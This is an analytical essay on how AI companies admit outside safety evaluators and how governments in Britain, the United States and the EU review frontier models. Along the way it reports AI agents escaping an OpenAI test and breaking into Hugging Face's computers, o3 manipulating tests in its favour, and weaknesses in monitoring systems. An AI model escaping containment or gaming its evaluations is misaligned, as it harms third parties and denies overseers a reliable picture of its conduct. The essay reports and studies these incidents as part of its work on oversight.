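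METR and Redwood themselves provide the best evidence that this matters. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from both non-profits examine its records. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that they stood by their findings and that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting were shaped by a wider worry that a report that went badly for OpenAI might deter other developers from calling in outsiders after a serious incident.

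OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone to produce that effect. The worry was reasonable, because the public would lose something if companies stopped admitting investigators. It is easier for a reviewer to recognise and refuse a bribe than to decide how much weight to give a public benefit that coincides with their own interest in being invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that privileged access "comes at a cost".

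Concern for its reputation gives an evaluator a reason to be strict. An AI company wants an assessment that governments and the public will believe, and an evaluator that approved everything could not supply one. The pollution auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, won business by being known as lenient. How much this concern protects an evaluator from pressure depends on whether outsiders can tell a lenient assessment from a strict one. To do that, they need to know what the evaluator saw and what it had to leave out.

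Companies have controlled some of that information in the past. OpenAI's communications and legal team had the right to approve the text of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. According to METR, this condition applied to no other report on METR's website. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, and each approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR told its readers about both conditions.

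### How long outsiders have had to test

OpenAI says it has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. Across the industry, publicly reported testing periods range from zero to more than 20 business days. These figures are a poor guide to how thorough the testing was, because companies report much of this information themselves and the number of days doesn't show how many people worked on the testing, which version of the model they tested or what records they had.

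Such disclosures can be incomplete, as in the case of OpenAI's model o3. In its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes as outside testers, and said that testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the candidates for release. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had complained of having little time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, compared with an earlier model. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

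Suppose a team has a one-in-ten chance of finding an obscure fault on any given day. Two days of testing would find it 19% of the time, six days 47% and twenty days 88%. If a team finds nothing in two days, the statement "outside experts found no problem" would be true, but the team would have learned very little about whether such a fault exists.

OpenAI and the researchers planned two days on site for the Hugging Face investigation, which grew to six days over three visits. The fuller set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data, so the six-day total doesn't reflect how late the evidence came. There was so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't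 look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

More testing time just before release would not solve the problem either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, months before the public sees it. The Hugging Face attack happened at that stage, so even a perfect test of the finished product would have come too late to prevent it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and outsiders can't examine those by sending questions to a chatbot. Apollo Research concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

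### The September pledges and the open letter

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators with the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow Anthropic and promised outsiders "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

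On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands.

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. They should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
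- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be subject to a time limit and protect only such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will survive such conclusions.
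- Access should match that of senior employees who assess the same risks, including private conversations with staff.

The list of signatories later grew to more than 200 and included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. Some signatories had an interest in the outcome. The chief executive of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity, but their organisations were candidates for the work. The conditions are still a useful standard for judging the later agreements, partly because the same organisations would soon have to decide whether to accept less. Even if a company met every condition, it would still decide whether to release a model, because the signatories asked for the means to find a danger and publish it, not for the power to stop a release.

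### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company learns much of what it needs from employees who know where to look. OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had dismissed three such employees for mishandling sensitive information and breaking company policies, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had worked on safety and had publicly criticised the industry or their employer. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

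OpenAI and the three employees it dismissed disagree about the reasons. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, but that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get that access removed. OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies more than once, that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

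No documents confirm either account. Each side had an obvious reason to prefer its own explanation, the three researchers' based on their principles and OpenAI's on confidentiality. A company must be able to dismiss an employee who leaks secrets, and having outsiders in the building makes such leaks easier. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and he expects it to make other staff more guarded whichever account is true.

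An OpenAI employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. Clear written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would protect the company's secrets without discouraging candour as much. The three former employees asked OpenAI to keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outside ones, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed.

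### Negotiations over publication

While the dispute over the dismissals continued, the companies were negotiating privately with evaluators. As late as 5 October, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at another company while embedded at one.

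Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, but redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of the sources said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October.

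Companies have good reason to fear leaks. Details of how a company trains its models may be very valuable to a competitor, and an evaluator's employee may be working for that competitor a year later. But the same details can be the best evidence of whether a model is dangerous. A ban on serving two companies at once would protect secrets, but it would also make each evaluator dependent on a single client. A METR team that could move to OpenAI next month has less to fear from displeasing Anthropic than a team with nowhere else to go.

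### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced the first agreement of this new kind on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

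Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR's terms are the top level. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more, can publish without approval and can challenge redactions. Those at the top level also get employee-like access. SecureBio started at the lowest level, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

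Anthropic has good reason to be careful with a newcomer, especially on a subject where a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic will also decide whether SecureBio moves up after its first review, which gives SecureBio an incentive to judge Anthropic's risk report favorably, even if Anthropic never says what it wants. Automatic promotion after a set number of reviews without a breach of confidentiality would keep the precaution and remove most of the pressure.

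The first test of the agreement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

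METR used its right to disclose the redactions. It summarized them at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, unlike the early readers of the Nimrod safety case. They still can't check the reasoning, which matters more than usual here because, by METR's account, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A trusted evaluator's summary is nearly as good as the evidence itself when the evidence is clear, but other experts might have read ambiguous evidence differently.

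### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). That is about 500 person-days of work, compared with at most 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms.

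The table compares these two agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model design | Only agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
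| Control of conclusions | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research publishes its own conclusions | Transluce has editorial control |
| Permitted redactions | Narrowly defined | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Its objections to redactions | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Requests that OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

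The three agreements look much the same on conclusions, the subject the companies and evaluators had argued about most publicly in October. The agreements differ more in what an evaluator can see and whom it can ask.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR takes no payment from any developer for this kind of work. Free computing lets the company decide how many experiments the evaluator can run, though it is not a reward if the evaluator can use it only for the evaluation.

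**Choice of staff.** Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want such a check, but a company could also use it to quietly exclude a persistent critic. An evaluator should therefore at least be able to publish how many people the company rejected. Boeing had much more power, because it could pick the members of its own certification unit. Congress took away part of that power after the 737 MAX crashes.

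**Interviews.** Apollo Research may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo Research may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

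The rule on confirmation has a fair purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. The rule on approaches is more worrying because an employee with a doubt about a model would have to tell the company about the conversation before having it, much as Boeing engineers had to ask permission before contacting the Federal Aviation Administration. Few people are likely to try this six weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute partly about talking to METR.

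Apollo Research will have access to selected unreleased models and to versions saved during training. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models, even alarming ones.

Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and finally to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it can also approach directly. The committee has authority inside the organisation and will receive the full, unredacted report, so the staff under review cannot filter what Transluce tells it. QinetiQ had no comparable way to bypass the project team that had hired it to review the Nimrod safety case.

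METR will carry out the third assessment, of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the agreed run and access. A second METR assessment, of whether OpenAI's monitoring detects misbehaviour, was still under discussion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

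Goodfire fits the description of an independent assessor least well. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An offer of that size resembles the job offers that patent examiners hope for, except that it goes to the whole organisation. Goodfire's refusal is evidence of its independence, but another firm might accept such an offer.

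### How far the access falls short of an employee's

The assessors have been fairly open about the limits of their access. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research called in September for access equivalent to an employee's, and in November accepted an agreement it describes as a pilot with a defined scope and a first step towards broader rights. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in a proposal published in October that outside investigators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Goodfire, by contrast, calls its access "deep".

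Critics outside the four organisations were blunter. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Korbak, who called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

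Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI had no legal duty to admit anyone, and these terms let outsiders see far more than they could when they tested only models nearly ready for release. But the terms fall well short of what Altman promised two months earlier. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which left the details of outside reviews open, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to that pledge, so technical limits can't fully explain the shortfall.

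OpenAI's disclosure practice has improved within a few months. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review its internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two organisations had no independent right to disclose any redactions. The November agreements at least let Apollo Research and Transluce tell readers when a redaction has weakened their evidence.

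### Job offers, donors and the AEF-1 standard

The open letter gives the AEF-1 standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an example of suitable terms. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A shared standard helps evaluators with little bargaining power, because when they refuse a bad clause they can point to a rule that their competitors also follow.

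The scientist Joseph Bak-Coleman has criticised the standard's treatment of job offers, donors and future access. Each can influence evaluators who receive no payment from the company under review.

The evidence on jobs is the strongest, though it comes from research on American patent examiners. AI companies recruit people with the skills to assess frontier models, at salaries that non-profits would struggle to match. Evaluators are already scarce, and a cooling-off period could make them even harder to find.

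Non-profit evaluators that refuse fees have to find money elsewhere, such as from donors, who may hope for particular findings. Donations could make an evaluator too lenient if the donor owns shares in an AI company, or too harsh if the donor strongly believes that AI is about to cause a disaster. Disclosing donations lets readers judge this risk, but the evaluator still has to find funding for the next year.

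Future access is the hardest of the three to regulate, since a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason. The letter's proposed remedies are protection from retaliation and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Anthropic's own criteria partly overlap with these. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but a rule about shares or fees cannot make a developer invite an evaluator back.

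### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

One remedy is to stop developers from choosing their evaluators or paying them directly. Under pooled funding, AI companies would pay into a common fund, which a separate body would use to pay evaluators. If that body also assigned the evaluators, a company could not shop for a lenient one. The Gujarat reform combined pooled funding with independent assignment.

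The threshold rule suggests how much each part might contribute. The earlier reviewer should accept a system if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1%. If an evaluator loses 2 by giving an unfavourable verdict, half in income and half in access, the threshold rises to 3%. A pooled fund removes the lost income and lowers the threshold to 2%, and a guarantee of future access is also needed to bring it back to 1%. A pooled fund would do little to reduce pressure on METR from the company it is assessing, because METR takes no fees from developers, but the fund could reduce METR's reliance on donors.

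Assignment is therefore the more valuable half, but also the harder one to arrange. Few organisations are qualified, and rotating them among companies would spread knowledge of trade secrets, which OpenAI and Anthropic fear. A more modest scheme might work sooner. The assigning body could keep a short list of qualified evaluators, let a company object to one only on stated grounds of security or conflict of interest, and publish the number of objections.

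Gujarat's backchecks may be easier to copy than its lottery, because a second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first evaluator's experiments on the same saved version of the model.

All these schemes depend on companies joining and staying in them. A developer that paid into a fund voluntarily could stop after a damaging report, which would restore much of the pressure the fund was meant to remove. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, could rely on a court order and a state regulator to get them into the factories.

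### What evaluators have achieved

Outside evaluators have published unfavourable findings about AI companies and their models. METR reported that OpenAI's o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. METR and Redwood published an account of the Hugging Face attack that embarrassed OpenAI, and later a summary of weaknesses in the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

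Outside evaluators have also changed what companies claim. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was little danger of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR published its original review, an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and an appendix on how the two reviews differ. Few safety reviewers in any industry show so clearly how their objections led to revisions. In aviation and nuclear power, outsiders have usually seen early drafts only after an accident and an inquiry.

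These examples come from published reports. Readers wouldn't know if an evaluator had softened a finding or decided not to pursue a question unless it said so, as METR and Redwood partly did. The published record is therefore good evidence that evaluators can criticise the companies that give them access, but it can't show how often they hold back.

No outside evaluator is known to have stopped the release of an AI system. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it judged the model unreliable and found that it frequently ignored instructions, according to AFP. The decision was expensive and, by OpenAI's own account of the model, correct. But OpenAI made it alone, and could have released the model without breaking any agreement with an evaluator.

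Companies can also change the conditions under which they would stop development. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic could argue that a pause does little good if an equally dangerous rival overtakes it. But METR's team could then convince the company that a model is unsafe, and development could still continue because Anthropic lacks a significant lead. Whether it has one depends partly on its rivals' unreleased models, which an evaluator who may work inside only one company at a time cannot check.

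## Governments as AI reviewers: national competition, institutes and audit laws

Anthropic will not pause development if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and many governments reason the same way about rival countries. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that examines frontier models, and all three want a strong AI industry at home. President Trump signed a safety accord with six companies in September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he said at the signing, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," using his preferred term for AI, and added that there would probably be no second place.

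### The case for a lenient reviewer at home

Suppose an American reviewer holds back an American model for six months. Patients, businesses and soldiers who would have used it go without. A Chinese developer, over whom the reviewer has no authority, spends that time catching up. If that developer then releases a model with the same faults, the world faces the same danger and the United States has lost its lead. The United States has also lost influence over the rules, because other countries tend to adopt the standards built into the products they buy. Its government also has less power to inspect the leading developers, since a government can most easily inspect those on its own territory. A strict reviewer in one country could therefore leave everyone less safe.

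American officials have made parts of this argument in public. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any office could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

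If there is a 50% chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, *H* in the threshold rule halves and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. If losing six months of the lead also doubles *D*, the threshold rises to about 3.9%.

### Replies to the argument

A rival's release reduces *H* only if it would cause the same harm rather than an additional one. If one model gives instructions for a particular weapon to anyone who asks, a second model that does so adds little harm. But if an AI agent escapes from a test and attacks another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, a similar escape in China would be a second accident, and refusing the American model would still have prevented the first.

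The same argument applies to the rival. Suppose two countries each have a model with a 3% chance of causing a disaster in which each country would lose 99. A country that waits to repair its model loses 1 through the delay. If only one country waits, it loses a further 2.5 and the other gains 2.5. Whatever the other country does, releasing adds about 3 to each country's expected loss, but the country that releases gains 3.5 by avoiding the delay and improving its position in the race. Both therefore release, and each expects to lose about 6, compared with 1 if both had waited.

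Neither country can reach the better result alone, so the competition argument is also a reason to seek an agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for one in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. An agreement works only if each side can check that the other is waiting, which is much harder with software than with missiles.

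Executives of leading companies might want a slowdown for selfish reasons, since it could preserve their lead. Employees who give up their jobs are less open to that suspicion. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Anthropic engineer resigned in 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI development, and Trump made a series of policy changes afterwards.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for digital technology, uses competition as an argument for more review. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that tough global competition puts pressure on some companies, which might lead them to sell products they had not tested enough. She suspected that some executives' warnings about extinction were marketing, but added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

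Whether competition justifies leniency depends on how far ahead a country is, how long the review takes, and whether rivals would slow down too. A government can make that judgement openly and still let its testers publish an honest estimate of the danger.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ministers told it to focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute has no statute of its own and cannot block a model. Companies choose whether to give it access, as they do with METR.

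AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart and has more than three times the staff. AP reports that the American centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the American centre's 2026 funding at $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and AISI's at almost six times that. These figures imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

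The documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Both developers must have disliked reporting them, although a company may welcome a tester who finds a weakness before criminals do. The documents are evidence that AISI finds faults, but because the developers wrote them, they are not evidence that AISI can publish a fault against a developer's wishes.

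National competition probably puts less pressure on Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) than on an American reviewer, because most of the frontier models it tests come from American companies. A harsh report would eliminate few British jobs. But the companies might respond by withdrawing AISI's access, and Britain also wants investment from them.

AISI has close ties to people in power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer counts these ties as a strength because AISI's findings reach people who can act on them. The ties could become a weakness if a prime minister wanted favorable findings about an investor's model, because AISI has no legal protection against such pressure.

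### The American centre loses its voice

The American body also began as an AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and asked it to help guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The second task made CAISI partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests. This conflict is a milder version of the one that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

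No statute sets out the centre's duties, and neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally required to listen to it. It still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions.

The administration has repeatedly intervened in the centre's work.

- In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding.
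- In May the centre had to delete an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.
- In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI.
- In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

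Burns's replacement resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research, according to AP.

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in assessments of models, while Sacks feared delay. The order to stop publishing came from the more cautious side, so the dispute was more complicated than an industry-friendly government silencing a strict reviewer. Security officials have a real reason for secrecy because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker. But secrecy hides any pressure on the testers, and a government that stops all publication also loses the benefit of publishing harmless findings.

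OpenAI called for the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed with officials preserving the unit's power. A company under review could support this policy because it wants good testing. It could also do so because it prefers civilian testers it has known for years to intelligence officials who could delay a release without explanation.

Before the ban on publication, CAISI's most prominent critical report, from September 2025, was about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its criticism helped American companies. The documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with several discoveries listed none by CAISI. Differences in money and staff may explain this as much as pressure does, and the developers may not have listed everything the government told them.

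The centre's partners can still publish. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Each question could serve a good or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised the danger. These results were useful public evidence, although they came from a company.

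The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House science committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the appropriations committee's ceiling allowed. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee that the president keeps its director or publishes its findings. The bill also asks for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some members have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department's main mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety testing.

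Others see the move towards the White House as an advantage, since it could bring the centre more attention and money. The case for the ties between Britain's AISI and the prime minister is similar. However, AISI's findings still appear in developers' public documents, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if ministers ignore them.

### Two blocked models and a delayed one

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, imposed export controls on two leading AI models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict who may receive a product abroad, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 13 June 2026). By 1 July the department had agreed to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). The government also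 delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model a few days before it went offline, and officials briefed the centre's head on what the model could do. Transformer reports that these evaluations had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

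The episode shows that an appeal to national competition does not always favour accepting safety claims. A government that wants to stay ahead also wants to keep its most powerful tools from its enemies, and Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. The harm from rivals getting such a model is part of *H*. But the blocked models could also help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems, so each week without them harmed security as well as costing money.

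The government published no assessment that would let outsiders judge whether it was right. The controls prevented harm for two or three weeks if the model was as dangerous as officials feared. Otherwise they were a false rejection, to which the administration's hostility to Anthropic may have contributed. A company that fears arbitrary refusal has a reason to cultivate friends in the White House rather than improve its evidence. Even a brief statement of reasons would have let Anthropic correct mistakes and the next developer avoid them.

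The administration announced on 3 August that it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret in September. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how long the testers have, whether silence from them counts as approval, or what happens after a bad result.

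### The European AI Office

Only the EU's reviewer, the European Commission's AI Office, has strong legal powers. It enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

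Developers do not need a license from the office before releasing a model, so Europeans may already be using a product when the office acts against it. This makes a false rejection more visible, because customers notice when a product disappears. The office also bears the burden of starting a case.

The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but those staff also handle research, policy and support for European AI companies. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened a whistleblower channel. It is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models. Until these are ready, it will have to rely heavily on what developers and outside evaluators provide.

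Both companies and the US government have pressed the EU to loosen its rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on important parts of the AI Act. The next month Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. An AI Office official who orders the recall of a leading American model therefore risks a trade dispute that could hurt European exporters with no connection to AI.

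The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026. Duties for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Lobbying may have been one reason, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, and enforcing duties that nobody could yet interpret would have caused many false rejections. The duties for general-purpose models, which cover the most serious dangers, kept their original date.

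The office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the office's first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Requests for information are a preliminary step that may lead to formal proceedings, although some newspapers called the questioning an investigation.

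Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers already dispute how far the office can go. Some argue that the Act covers only models on the market, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the office will not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they do apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. If courts accept this view, the office can act after an escape but cannot inspect a test that might allow one. The question will probably reach the courts, because a developer given a large fine would have good reason to challenge it.

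### Voluntary audits under the White House accord

Governments can also require or encourage companies to hire outside auditors. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

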